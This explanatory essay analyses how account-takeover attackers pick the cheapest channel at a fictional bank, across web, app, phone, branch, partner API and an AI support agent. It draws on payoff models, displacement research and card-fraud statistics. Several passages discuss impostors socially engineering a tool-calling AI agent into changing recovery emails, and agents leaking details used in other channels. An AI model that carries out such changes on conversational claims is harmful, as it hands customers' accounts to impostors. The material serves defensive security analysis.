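# How attackers choose the weakest channel when an organization answers through both people and AI

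## Channels, account changes and identity checks

Most organizations accept the same request through several channels, which are ways of making a request to the organization. A bank customer can change account details through the website or app, by phone, at a branch, through another company's software that the bank has given access, or, increasingly, by typing to an AI system that can make the change itself. A member of staff decides whether to carry out the request in a human channel, while software decides in an automated channel, using either fixed rules or an AI model. The checks can differ considerably between channels. This matters for fraud because someone who wants control of another person's account can choose which channel to use.

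A caller to Larch Bank, an invented bank, gives the name of a customer, Ruth Hale, and asks for a new password and a new recovery email (the address the bank writes to when a customer cannot log in). Honest customers often ask for this after changing jobs or abandoning an old mailbox. It is also about the most useful thing an impostor could ask for, since whoever holds the recovery email can reset the password again later. The request is therefore a high-risk action, meaning one that gives control of an account or moves value. An outsider gaining control of someone else's account is called an account takeover.

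Account takeovers often begin with social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a person or an AI agent instead of breaking software. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) reports more than 5,100 complaints of account takeover between January and November 2025, with losses above $262 million. In nearly all the social engineering cases, the criminals changed the password to lock the owner out.

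### The same request in six channels

Larch Bank's rules are fictional, though most of them resemble practice that regulators and researchers describe.

On the website, software decides using Ruth's username and a one-time code, a short single-use number that the bank sends to her phone or that an app on her phone generates. A correct code is evidence that the person typing has the phone or can find out what is on its screen, but not that Ruth typed the code into the bank's real website rather than a copy. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the digital identity guidelines that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in July 2025, classes one-time codes as not phishing-resistant and puts extra restrictions on codes sent by text message or voice call. Larch's log for this channel records the time, the network address, the phone number that received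 the code, and whether the code matched.

The app's checks are stricter. Ruth's phone holds a passkey, a cryptographic key that signs her in once she unlocks the phone and works only with the genuine site or app. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) lists phishing resistance among the benefits of passkeys. Among the liabilities, it lists losing the key with the device unless the customer has synced it through a service such as iCloud. The app asks for the passkey again before it changes a recovery email. Logging in this way is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires two or more different kinds of proof: something you know, something you have or something you are. Here the two kinds are the phone and the fingerprint or PIN that unlocks it. As on the website, software makes the decision, and the log also records an identifier for the device.

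On the phone line, an employee makes the decision. They ask knowledge questions that in theory only the customer can answer, covering date of birth, address and a recent payment. If something seems off, the employee can hang up and call back on the number on file, which tests whether the caller can answer that phone. Schechter and colleagues tested security questions in 2009 and found that acquaintances guessed the answers in 17% of attempts, while 20% of users had forgotten their own answers six months later, as summarised in *We've Disabled MFA for You* (Amft, Krause and colleagues, 2023). The FFIEC, the council through which US bank regulators issue joint guidance, notes in *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems* (2021) that reliable verification generally does not depend on such questions alone. Larch's log holds the employee's ID, a recording of the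 call, and a typed note that the caller passed, which does not show which answers were right.

A branch employee has better evidence because they can compare the customer's face with a passport or driving licence. The Federal Reserve's toolkit *Account Takeover Fraud* describes how these checks can still fail when impostors present forged documents or press staff to skip a step. According to the toolkit, branch fraud scales less well than digital attacks, presumably because someone has to appear in person. The log holds the employee's name and, if the employee made one, a scan of the document.

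Larch also lets other companies' software send it commands through a programming interface. Ruth has allowed a budgeting service to read her transactions and update her contact details this way. To change her email address, the service sends the new address with a token, a string of characters that the bank issued when she gave permission. The bank's software decides whether to accept the change. The token is better proof of which service sent the request than of who asked for it, so the bank relies on the service to have checked the user's identity. The bank's log records the service's identifier.

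The FFIEC guidance distinguishes this from an arrangement in which the partner keeps the customer's own username and password. In the bank's log, a visit by such a partner looks much like a visit from Ruth. The guidance suggests that banks compare the controls on partner access with those on customers who come directly. AI agents have brought a newer form of password sharing. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (October 2026) reports that large US banks are finding AI agents they never vetted at work inside customers' accounts, in many cases because the customer handed over a password.

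The last channel is the chat window on Larch's public website, where an AI support agent answers. An AI support agent is a system built on a language model that talks to customers or staff and can call tools, which are functions in the bank's software that look up or change accounts. Larch has instructed its agent to use the same questions as the phone line. If the tool that changes a customer's email address accepts whatever the model sends, the model determines whether the change goes through, based on a conversation. If the tool will not run without a valid one-time code, ordinary software makes that decision and the model only passes the request along.

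The log consists of a transcript and an entry for the tool call, and that entry may contain little detail. *When AI Agents Take Actions* (Willing, 2026), a feature in the trade publication CX Today, describes how a staff member's action is logged with a user ID, the button clicked and the time, whereas an AI agent's action is often logged under "System". Unless the bank stores the model's reasoning with the action, its investigators cannot tell why the agent accepted a fraudulent request.

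### Four steps and one customer record

Every channel goes through the same four steps. It receives a request, establishes who is asking, decides whether that person may have what they ask for, and carries out the request.

Verifying who is asking is different from deciding what to allow, though the two are easy to confuse because the first usually settles the second. Ruth's husband may prove who he is and still have no right to change her email. The budgeting service has sound credentials, but they don't settle whether a budgeting service should be able to replace a recovery address, and a bank that never considered that question has probably allowed it by default. Even Ruth, fully identified, might be blocked by a rule against changing the email and the password on the same day.

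Channels usually differ in these two middle steps. The app establishes identity with a cryptographic key, while the phone line uses a birthday. The website applies its rules without exceptions, while a phone employee may have some discretion to make exceptions out of kindness. Every channel then carries out the change the same way, by adding one new entry to one customer record. That entry doesn't restrict the use of the new address based on how strong the identity check was. An hour after a caller changes the address by answering three knowledge questions, every other channel sends its messages there. A weak check in one channel can therefore supply the proof that a stricter channel relies on.

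The NIST guidelines treat changing the phone number that receives login codes as adding a new means of login. They require the customer to log in first, at either the highest assurance level the account supports or the level at which the new means of login will be used, whichever is lower. When a customer adds a new recovery address, the organization has to send a confirmation code to it. The code shows that the requester can read the new mailbox but not that they own the account, so the organization depends on the earlier identity check to establish ownership. An organization can also move the decision from the individual channels to a policy engine, a single service outside the conversation that decides whether a requested action is allowed.

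### Why account recovery is often weaker than login

Suppose Ruth has now left her phone on a train. She can no longer use her passkey, receive the website's code or answer a call-back, so she needs account recovery, the procedure for restoring access to someone who cannot log in the normal way. NIST defines recovery fairly narrowly, so a customer who has forgotten a password but can still log in by another means is only replacing the password. The same request from the same caller can therefore be routine maintenance or full recovery, depending on what the caller still has.

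Login can require a customer's strongest proof of identity, but account recovery begins when that proof is missing, so the organization has to accept something else. The substitute is usually weaker or slower, since otherwise the organization would use it for login. NIST recognises four recovery methods: a code the customer saved earlier, a code sent to an address on file, a code sent to a trusted contact, and a repeat of the original identity check. It expects recovery to be less convenient than login and possibly to involve long waits. It allows organizations to send recovery codes by email, although it prohibits email for login codes. To offset some of the risk, NIST requires organizations to notify the customer after every recovery, explain how to report a recovery the customer didn't request, and support at least two notification addresses per account.

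How much weaker recovery is in practice depends on the organization. Amft and colleagues opened accounts on 71 websites in August and September 2022, switched on MFA, waited a week, and then reported losing a bag containing their phone and wallet. They regained access to 37 accounts and permanently lost 30; four sites never answered. For 26 of the 37, access to the account's email was enough. Four sites restored access immediately without asking any questions. In two cases, the support team emailed the account's owner for approval at the address that had sent the request, so the researchers approved their own reset.

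The researchers owned the accounts and the mailboxes, so the experiment measures how far MFA is reduced to the security of an email account, not how often a stranger would succeed. Six of the accounts had used email as the second factor from the start. The sample also left out sites that required an existing contract, so it included no banks. Ten of the websites refused anyone without the original proof or the backup set up in advance, and a customer like Ruth would have lost those accounts permanently. Three sites instead imposed a waiting period of 3 to 14 days and sent repeated warnings to the address on file, so that a real owner could object.

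Recovery also tends to move the request from software to people. Amft and colleagues read the help pages of 1,303 websites that offered MFA and found that the most common recovery route was contacting support (491 sites), followed by backup codes (451). A customer who cannot pass the app's checks ends up explaining the problem to a person, and an impostor can give the same explanation. According to the FFIEC guidance, attackers have frequently deceived call centre and help desk staff into resetting passwords.

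Better login methods have not closed this gap and may have widened it. In *Lost and Found*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Rao (2025) traced login from passwords through fingerprints to passkeys and found that recovery still relied on text messages and email. Passkeys make the problem more visible because a customer can lose one completely. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) compares keys that never leave one device with keys that a password manager copies between devices, and reports that services have not widely adopted the proposed ways to recover device-bound keys. Syncing helps if the customer has other devices and remembers the master password.

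### From chatbots that answer to agents that act

A few years ago, the chat window would hardly have belonged on Larch's list. Willing describes older support chatbots as giving scripted answers without acting on accounts, and passing anyone who wanted to move money or change data to a member of staff. An attacker who fooled one could get only a wrong answer. During 2025 and 2026, companies began connecting language models to their back-end systems, and the newer agents can issue refunds, change account details and reset passwords.

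*DBS rolls out Gen AI chatbot* (Ang, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the Singaporean bank DBS was introducing a generative assistant, DBS Joy, to answer corporate clients' queries. In July 2026, DBS (2026) announced that Joy could complete tasks for its 350,000 corporate users in Singapore, such as finding a payment instead of explaining how to find it. Most of the announced tasks are still look-ups like this, but the bank planned to let its assistant for individual customers block and replace cards in the last quarter of 2026. In the UK, Starling Bank announced in March 2026 an assistant that sets up savings transfers and organises bill payments when a customer asks (*Starling launches UK's first Agentic AI financial assistant*, 2026).

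Both banks put their assistants behind the login. DBS activates the new abilities only after a customer has logged in, and Starling's assistant lives inside its app. The agent can therefore rely on whatever proof of identity the login required. An agent that serves people who cannot log in has no such proof. Ruth's request is hardest to handle here, because her phone is gone and the agent has to establish who she is from what she types, unless the bank gives it another check. A mistake at that point is serious because the agent can change accounts, as the Instagram takeovers of 2026 showed.

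Larch Bank can answer the same request in six ways. To change Ruth's email address, the app requires a cryptographic key, the branch requires a passport, and the phone line and chat window require only a few facts about her that other people may know.

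## How an attacker chooses between channels

Someone who wants Ruth Hale's account could look for the channel with the loosest checks. An attacker who makes a living from account takeover also has to consider what each attempt costs and how many attempts fit into a day, and these can matter more than how strict the check is. Herley's basic condition for this kind of crime, in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, is that the average gain from an attack must be greater than the average cost. The average includes failed attempts, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money.

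An attempt is worth making only if the attacker's average net gain, g = pV − k, is above zero. Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, V is what a success is worth to the attacker, and k is the cost of the attempt. An attacker with limited hours would compare channels by gain per hour, which is g multiplied by the number of attempts that fit into an hour.

### Three channels at Larch Bank

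The bank and the figures in this example are fictional. A successful takeover is worth $500 to the attacker, whichever channel they use.

| Channel | Chance of success (p) | Cost per attempt (k) | Net gain per attempt (g) | Attempts per hour | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web login | 0.0001 | $0.05 | $0 | any number | $0 |
| Phone line with staff | 0.08 | $15 | $25 | 4 | $100 |
| AI support agent | 0.02 | $0.50 | $9.50 | 200 | $1,900 |

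On the website, one attempt in 10,000 gets in. An attempt brings in 5 cents on average and costs 5 cents, so the attacker expects no profit, however many attempts they make. On the phone line, eight calls in 100 succeed, and an average call brings in $40. Each call costs $15, mostly for the caller's time. The AI support agent makes the change for two impostors in 100, so an average chat brings in $10. But a chat costs 50 cents because software can do the typing, and the attacker can run 200 chats an hour.

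Larch's agent is stricter than its phone staff, turning away 98 of every 100 impostors while the staff turn away 92. The agent is still the weakest channel because attackers gain the most from it. They take over four accounts in an hour of attacks on the agent, compared with about a third of an account in an hour of calls to the phone line.

An attempt breaks even when its chance of success, p, equals its cost, k, divided by the value of a success, V. With these figures, that is 3% for the phone line and 0.1% for the agent. Because a chat costs the attacker a thirtieth as much as a call, an attempt on the agent must be a thirtieth as likely to succeed for both channels to be equally unprofitable.

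Suppose Larch improves the agent, for example by making the tool that changes email addresses require a one-time code in nearly all cases, and p falls to 0.0008. An average chat now brings in 40 cents and costs the attacker 50. The attacker moves to the phone line and makes $100 an hour there, about 95% less than before. They would switch even before chat became unprofitable, because the agent also yields $100 an hour at p = 0.002, and below that the phone line pays more.

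This result is good for Larch, but it depends on calls staying slow and expensive. If software can place the calls and do the talking, the attacker might manage 80 attempts an hour at $1 each. With p still at 0.08, each call would net an average of $39, or $3,120 an hour. That is more than the agent yielded before the fix, even though the phone staff are just as careful as they were. The break-even success rate for the phone line would drop from 3% to 0.2%, so p would go from less than three times the break-even rate to forty times it.

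Herley distinguishes scalable attacks, where reaching twice as many people adds very little cost, from attacks whose cost rises in proportion to the number of people attacked. Phishing emails are scalable. Herley classes labour-intensive social engineering as non-scalable because each victim takes up some of the attacker's time. An AI support agent makes one kind of social engineering more scalable, since software can now hold both sides of the conversation. Automated calling would do the same for social engineering by phone.

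Treating V as fixed probably overstates what the attacker earns. Herley argues that turning access into money is much harder than gaining access. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves often need money mules, people who accept a stolen transfer and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. A mule can accept only one or two transfers before they start to bounce, and the supply of mules limits how much thieves can cash out. If Larch's attacker can empty only one account an hour, they need 50 chats, which cost $25, and make $475 an hour from the agent instead of $1,900. The phone line still yields $100 because it already produced less than one account an hour. The agent remains the better channel, but by a factor of about five instead of nineteen.

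V also differs between customers. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that an attacker who spends effort on each victim reaches far fewer people and must make up for it by choosing victims worth more than average. In the Larch example, a human caller would match the chat window's $1,900 an hour if the accounts were worth $6,125 each. This works only if a few customers hold much more than the rest and the attacker can tell from outside which ones they are. When both are true, a slow and costly channel can still attract the most damaging attacks.

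### Trying again

The hourly figures assume that the attacker spreads attempts over many customers. An attacker who wants Ruth's account can try it several times. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, whatever the results of the others, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Five phone calls, each with an 8% chance of success, give an attacker a 34% chance of getting through at least once, take 75 minutes and cost $75. Fifty chats, each with a 2% chance of success, give a 64% chance, take 15 minutes and cost $25. Larch's AI agent is a quarter as likely as its phone staff to let any single attempt through, but the attacker is nearly twice as likely to get through by chat because they can make many more attempts.

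*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) uses a more general version of this formula for targets with several defences in a row. If an attempt has to get past two independent checks and each fails 2% of the time, the chance of passing both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. The chance that at least one of fifty chats succeeds is then about 2% instead of 64%. Lohn's main result is that a few extra defences can offset an exponential increase in the number of attempts. The defences have to be independent, though. Two sets of questions are in practice one defence if someone holding Ruth's stolen bank statement could answer both.

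The attempts are rarely independent either, which can help or hurt the bank. Lohn points out that when attackers repeat a technique against one target, defences that stop it once will typically keep stopping it. Repeated attempts by a worm (a program that spreads copies of itself) therefore tend to all fail or all succeed against that target. Similarly, an impostor who fails because they don't know Ruth's last payment won't know it in the next chat. An average p of 2% might mean that every customer is at a 2% risk in each chat, or that 2% of customers have had their details stolen and the rest are safe. In the second situation, an attacker who picks a customer at random has a 2% chance of success whether they try one chat or fifty.

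Shared logs also lower the chance that later attempts succeed. If Larch's phone staff can see that someone failed the questions twice this morning, they will be more suspicious of the third call. Without shared logs, the bank has in effect chosen to make the attempts independent, because each employee is unaware of the earlier ones.

An excuse that works on one employee may fail on the next, but a fault in the agent or its tools is present in every conversation. Once an attacker finds a request that the tool carries out without any check, p is close to 1 until somebody repairs the fault. At p = 1, the chat window in the example would yield $99,900 an hour if the attacker could empty 200 accounts in that time. The 2% that Larch measured before the discovery is a poor estimate of p afterward.

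Lohn also considers attackers who learn from each failure, and treats each attempt as a chance for the defender to notice. In the simplest version, there is one check, and Larch locks the account as soon as it notices an attack. If Larch notices one failed attempt in twenty, the chat attacker has a 29% chance of getting into Ruth's account before the lock, and the phone attacker has a 63% chance. Without the lock, both would get in eventually. Noticing failures hurts the chat attacker more because they fail an average of 49 times before a success, against 11 or 12 times on the phone. Lohn's own formula uses the average number of failures directly and gives 8% for the chat window, which is too low because some attackers succeed early. Counting failed attempts per account therefore stands to protect a high-volume automated channel more than a phone line.

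### Using one channel to get through another

So far each channel has had its own fixed p. In practice, p depends on what the attacker already knows, which can include information learned elsewhere.

Banks' contact centres have seen this for years. In a 2014 post, the Atlanta Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central banking system, reported figures that the phone-security company Pindrop had gathered from its clients. One call in 2,500 was fraudulent, and fraudsters made five calls on average before they had enough information to commit the fraud. Losses came to 57 cents for every call received, or roughly $1,400 for each fraudulent one. Pindrop sells protection against such calls, so its figures may run high, but the calls would be worth making even if the true losses were much smaller.

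Attackers often gather information through one channel and steal through another. Ginovsky, in *Criminals target contact centers to enable fraud in other channels*, reports on interviews that Shirley Inscoe of the research firm Aite Group held at 19 of the 40 largest US financial institutions. Callers collected one small detail at a time, rang back to reach a different employee, and then mostly used the details online or in the mobile app. About three quarters of the interviewees said organised crime rings were the main fraud threat to their contact centres.

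The design fails because the caller learns from each call, but the bank doesn't connect the calls to see the pattern. Each employee sees only a caller who got one answer wrong, as honest customers often do. According to Ginovsky, Inscoe also thought it was a mistake to leave the judgement to front-line staff, and wanted software to pass doubtful callers to someone with security training.

In the clearest published case, attackers took over the accounts of Mat Honan, a technology journalist at *Wired*, in August 2012, mainly by phoning customer support. *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking* (Honan, 2012) recounts that Amazon's procedures let the attackers see the last four digits of a credit card, which Amazon considered harmless enough to display. Apple's support staff accepted those digits and a billing address as proof of identity, and issued a temporary password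 even though the caller had failed to answer Honan's security questions.

That reset gave the attackers a way into Honan's other accounts, because the Apple mailbox was the recovery address for a Google account, and the Google account led to Twitter. The attackers called Apple at 4:33 p.m. By 5:02 they had reset the Twitter password, and by 5:05 they had erased Honan's phone, tablet and laptop, apparently to stop Honan from getting back in. The laptop held more than a year of family photos that were not backed up.

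Each rule seems reasonable on its own. Showing four digits helps customers tell their cards apart, and a support line needs some way to help people who have forgotten their answers. Honan soon needed the same help, because when Honan called Apple, the employee had opened the wrong customer's file and Honan couldn't answer its security questions. The employee offered the same easier alternative. But Apple relied on the digits being secret, and it couldn't control whether other companies revealed them. Apple said afterwards that its staff had not completely followed internal policies. However, support employees had told Honan twice that those details were all they needed, and *Wired* got the same result on another account the following Monday. This suggests that the problem was a weak policy rather than a careless employee.

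The attackers wanted Honan's three-character Twitter name, and one of them said that they simply liked it. Honan felt lucky that they hadn't gone on to his online banking. Herley thinks this is almost certainly wrong, because the attackers had spent several hours getting a Twitter account and an iTunes account, which would have disappointed anyone hoping to make money. Herley's argument covers only attackers who want money, so he and Honan can both be right about different kinds of attacker. The profit condition explains why thieves leave most accounts alone, but it doesn't protect someone who owns something that a bored 19-year-old happens to like.

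Combining channels changes the Larch figures too. Suppose the chat agent will confirm a customer's address to anyone who seems plausible, because doing so changes nothing on the account. It does this in half of all chats, so each address costs the attacker about $1. If knowing the address raises the chance of success on the phone from 8% to 25%, the attacker nets an average of $109 per call instead of $25, or $436 an hour at four calls an hour. Larch's fraud report would list all of these losses under the phone line. A bank that tests each channel separately would find no problem with the agent and might spend its money on retraining the phone staff, when it would be cheaper to stop the agent from confirming addresses.

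### Displacement

When Larch fixed its agent, the attacker in the example switched to the phone line. Criminologists call this displacement, meaning that crime shifts after someone makes it harder to commit in one way. *Displacement* (Andresen, 2010), an encyclopedia entry, lists five kinds that Thomas Reppetto described in the 1970s. Offenders can change the place (territorial displacement), the time (temporal), the method (tactical), the victim (target) or the type of crime (functional). Robert Barr and Ken Pease later added perpetrator displacement, in which a new offender takes up the opportunities that another has left.

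Switching from chat to phone to reach the same customers is tactical displacement. Taking the same chat method to another bank is target displacement, and switching from account takeover to selling fake concert tickets is functional displacement. If the police arrest the attacker but Larch leaves the agent as it was, Larch should expect another attacker to take over, which is perpetrator displacement.

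Andresen, following Steven Lab, sets out what would have to be true for displacement to be complete, with prevention only moving crime around, as many people assume. Offenders would need to commit a fixed number of crimes whatever the difficulty, much as a diabetic needs a fixed amount of insulin at any price. They would also need suitable alternatives and a willingness to change their habits. Finally, they would have to act rationally, because someone who ignores risk and reward has no reason to move. Andresen notes that this last assumption undermines the idea of complete displacement, because if offenders respond to risk and reward, some will stop once crime becomes risky enough or its rewards small enough. Similarly, in the payoff model, when g is negative in every channel, the attacker's best option is to do something else.

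The model is a numerical version of the rational choice view of crime, which treats offending as the result of decisions. *Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) developed this view with the idea of "choice-structuring properties", the opportunities, costs and benefits particular to each kind of crime. Offenders move most easily between crimes with similar properties. For channels, p, V and k cover many of these properties, but they leave out things that matter to real people, such as whether an attacker can bear to lie to a sympathetic employee for ten minutes.

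The evidence suggests that displacement is usually partial. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or riskier, for instance with better locks. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations, and when it did, the amount of crime that moved was on average smaller than the amount prevented. In 27%, crime also fell in places or among targets that the measure didn't cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

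Offenders who are stopped don't always look for another target, partly because a new one takes effort to find and may be unfamiliar. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, only 43% said they would look for another opportunity after something had stopped them. Offenders may also overestimate how far a new measure reaches. An attacker who finds Larch's chat agent suddenly strict might reasonably guess that the phone line has changed too.

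Larch would be unwise to rely on these averages, because most of the studies behind them measured whether crime moved to nearby streets. Andresen notes that researchers have studied tactical displacement much less, and channel switching is mostly tactical. In the study by David Weisburd and colleagues that Andresen describes, drug dealing and prostitution did not move to nearby streets, but offenders did change their tactics. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, collected studies published up to March 2021 and found that few evaluations examined unintended consequences. Switching channels is also easier than moving to another street, because a burglar has to get to know the new street, while an attacker can find Larch's phone number next to its chat window.

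### Weakest links

Economists have studied the same problem from the defender's side. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) examined public goods, which benefit a whole group whoever pays for them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount available is the sum of what the members contribute. Hirshleifer described a weakest-link rule, under which it equals the smallest contribution, and a best-shot rule, under which it equals the largest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied these rules to computer systems and illustrated them with a city's defences. The city's safety depends on the lowest point if it has one wall of uneven height, but on the highest wall if it has several, one behind another.

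Larch's channels all write to the same customer record, so an attacker needs to get through only the weakest one. Varian worked out how much effort each participant will make when each bears its own costs. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by doing more than the participant who does least, so the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone. At a bank, the participants are departments. The app team can add passkeys, but if the phone team has a budget for short calls and sees few of the resulting losses in its own accounts, its three knowledge questions will set the level for both. A seventh channel can therefore make Ruth's account less safe but not safer, and Varian found that when costs differ between participants, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable.

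Varian's remedy is a standard of care that every participant must meet, with liability for those who fall below it. Another is a single check that every request must pass, whichever channel it came through. Like a second wall behind a city's uneven outer one, the check still has to be passed by an attacker who has found the weakest channel.

Varian's paper also covers an attacker who exerts effort. The outcome depends on each side's ratio of the cost of effort to the potential gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep them away. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make the greatest possible effort and the attacks continue anyway. Cheap automated calls lower the attacker's ratio, so a phone line can become untenable even if the bank changes nothing.

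*Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) contrasts the weakest-link game, where one breach harms everybody, with the weakest-target game, where the attacker hits only the least protected participant. Larch's own channels are in a weakest-link game, but Larch and its competitors are closer to a weakest-target game, because an attacker who wants $500 from anybody will pick the easiest bank. Grossklags and colleagues found that participants in a weakest-target game nearly always spend more on protection than is best for the group. Each tries to stay just ahead of the least protected, so part of the spending only determines which bank's customers lose money.

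*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models an attacker who chooses repeatedly. In each round the attacker uses the cheapest attack that is still profitable, the defender blocks it, and the attacker moves to the next cheapest. Böhme and Moore also saw this pattern in payment-card fraud. Their numerical example has 25 possible attacks. The cheapest costs $15,000, each further one costs $1,000 more, and a success does $25,000 of damage. A defender who knows all the costs blocks the eleven cheapest attacks in advance and never suffers one, because the twelfth would cost $26,000. A defender who is unsure of the order does better to block fewer at the start and then block others as the attacker uses them. With moderate uncertainty, this defender blocks nine at the start, suffers attacks in about 6% of rounds, and gets a 53% return on security spending, compared with 31% for a defender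 who must choose all defenses at the outset.

By this argument, Larch might sensibly leave some channels alone until attackers show an interest. Böhme and Moore caution that they count only the defender's own costs, not the harm to others. That is a large omission for account takeover, which customers like Ruth discover first. Waiting is also riskier when the attack is fast. Larch would have time to react if an attacker took over four accounts an hour, but not if a software fault opened every account.

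### When attackers do go to the weakest channel

Taken literally, the weakest-link claim predicts far more crime than there is. Most internet users have some weakness, yet most come to no apparent harm in a given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this by arguing that an attacker who targets millions of people has to profit on average. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million dogs would cost far more than it brings in.

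An attacker has to discover each customer's weaknesses separately, but a bank's phone procedure is the same for all its customers, so the attacker has to discover its weakness only once. This makes the weakest-link claim more convincing for an organization's channels than for its customers. The attack must still be profitable, which protects some channels that have poor checks. Larch's branch staff might be the easiest to fool, but few thieves will travel to a branch and appear on camera for $500.

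The claim also depends on the attacker knowing the alternatives. Böhme and Moore assume that the attacker knows the exact cost of every attack and only the defender is unsure. Real attackers have to find out by trying, and may never learn that a partner's programming interface accepts email changes. This protects an organization somewhat, but only until one attacker discovers the weakness and shares or sells it.

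Switching channels also has to be cheap. If moving from chat to phone means spending $2,000 on callers who sound like Larch's customers, the attacker needs 20 hours at $100 an hour to earn it back. A professional group would probably accept that, but someone working alone with chat software might not. If the chat attack runs unattended, attackers with time to spare can phone the bank while it runs, so they will already be using every profitable channel. Fixing the agent then removes the chat losses without sending anyone to the phone line, because they were already calling.

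The attacker's own skills may matter most in this choice. Persuading a tired employee has little in common with getting a language model to call a tool, and an attacker who is good at one may be very bad at the other. Once Larch has fixed its agent, an attacker who is good only with language models can learn to use the phone and earn $100 an hour, or keep earning $1,900 an hour at another bank whose agent still has the old fault.

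## What payment fraud data show about movement between channels

Payment fraud is the best-measured test of whether attackers change channels, because banks and regulators count losses by channel every year. Card companies and lawmakers have also twice made some channels much harder to attack while leaving others almost unchanged. First, shops began to read a chip on the customer's card, which did not protect website payments. Later, European law required MFA for most electronic payments, but it exempted some kinds and could not bind sellers in other parts of the world.

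If attackers had simply moved, fraud in the unprotected channel should have risen by about as much as it fell in the protected one. But a rise alone doesn't establish displacement, because online fraud can also grow when customers buy more online or thieves steal more card numbers. Dividing losses by spending removes much of the effect of growth in spending. Analysts usually quote the result in basis points, where one basis point is 0.01%, or $1 lost for every $10,000 spent.

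### Chip cards and remote payments

A magnetic stripe gives the same data every time a terminal reads it, so a copy of the stripe works as well as the card. A chip holds a secret key that the bank that issued the card also has. For each payment, the chip uses the key to calculate a new code from the payment's details, and the bank checks the code by doing the same calculation. Someone who records one payment shouldn't be able to produce the code for the next. Many countries also require a PIN, which stops a thief from using a stolen card. Neither the chip nor the PIN protects remote payments, where the customer types the card number into a website or gives it by phone or post.

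The UK finished introducing chip cards in 2005. According to *Chip and Skim* (2012), fraudsters then moved to remote payments. They also made magnetic-stripe copies of chip cards, so counterfeit fraud rose at first. Banque de France (2023) reports that fraudsters in Europe also turned to remote payments and to regions that had not adopted chips. Fumiko Hayashi of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City (2025) notes that remote fraud rates rose significantly in many countries during the 2000s, immediately after they switched to chips.

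The timing fits displacement, but online shopping was growing quickly in the same years. American Banker's *Common knowledge was wrong* reports that merchants and card networks in the US disagreed about whether chips had pushed fraud online, and another American Banker article attributes the growth of remote fraud to e-commerce and data breaches. Both sides had an interest in the answer, since merchants were paying for the new terminals that the networks wanted them to install.

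Total losses are a poor guide to whether fraud has moved between channels. *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) reports that UK card fraud rose by 55% between 2010 and 2017, to £566 million, but the fraud rate fell from 7.4 to 7.0 basis points because spending grew faster than fraud. The last stage of the decline in counterfeiting also had no visible effect on remote fraud. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, counterfeit losses fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, while remote purchase fraud went from £432.3 million to £423.5 million.

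In Australia, card networks made shops liable for counterfeit fraud in 2013 and 2014 if they had not installed chip terminals, but cash machines had until the end of 2016 to switch. King found that counterfeit fraud increased after the shops' deadlines, because copied cards still worked at cash machines, and fell significantly in 2017. This is better evidence of a gap between channels than the rise in online fraud, because counterfeit fraud fell once the gap closed.

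### The magnetic stripe in the United States

The US began switching to chip cards a decade after Europe and relied on liability instead of a legal requirement. Until October 2015, the bank that issued a card generally bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit in a shop. After that date, the shop bore it if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop's terminal could read only the stripe. If both sides had adopted chips, or neither had, the loss stayed with the bank. This resembles the liability rule Varian proposed for weakest-link systems, because the loss falls on whichever side has kept the weaker equipment.

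Hayashi found no jump in remote fraud on US debit cards. On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, the remote fraud rate rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, when chips still accounted for less than 5% of in-person payments. Over the next two years the increase was under 2 basis points, and between 2017 and 2019 it was a little over 2. At the 2013 to 2015 pace, the rate would have reached about 22 in 2019. The actual rate, counting losses to banks, merchants and cardholders, was about 21.

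Hayashi suggests that US merchants and banks already had fairly advanced defences for remote payments by 2015, whereas countries that adopted chips earlier did so before online shopping was large enough to justify such defences. The other explanation is that fraudsters had little reason to move away from in-store fraud. American cards kept their magnetic stripes, and a terminal that cannot read a chip may fall back on the stripe, which is a weaker check.

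A second Kansas City Fed briefing by Hayashi compares in-person fraud on the big networks, which generally don't ask for a PIN, with fraud on the smaller debit networks that grew out of cash machines and traditionally do ask for one. From 2017 to 2021, the in-person fraud rate rose from 10.1 to 14.9 basis points on the big networks and fell from 6.5 to 3.7 on the PIN networks. The table gives the rates for the two main types of in-person fraud, in basis points.

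| Network | Type of fraud | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, Mastercard and Discover | Counterfeit cards | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Visa, Mastercard and Discover | Lost or stolen cards | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| PIN networks | Counterfeit cards | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| PIN networks | Lost or stolen cards | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Chips at first cut counterfeiting on the big networks, to 6.6 basis points in 2017, but by 2022 it had climbed back to about the same share of total spending as in 2015. By then, nearly 90% of in-person debit payments used a chip in both the card and the reader, so the counterfeiting presumably came from the small and shrinking fraction of payments that still relied on the stripe. Hayashi thinks card skimming, in which criminals fit hidden devices to card readers to copy stripes, may partly explain the rise.

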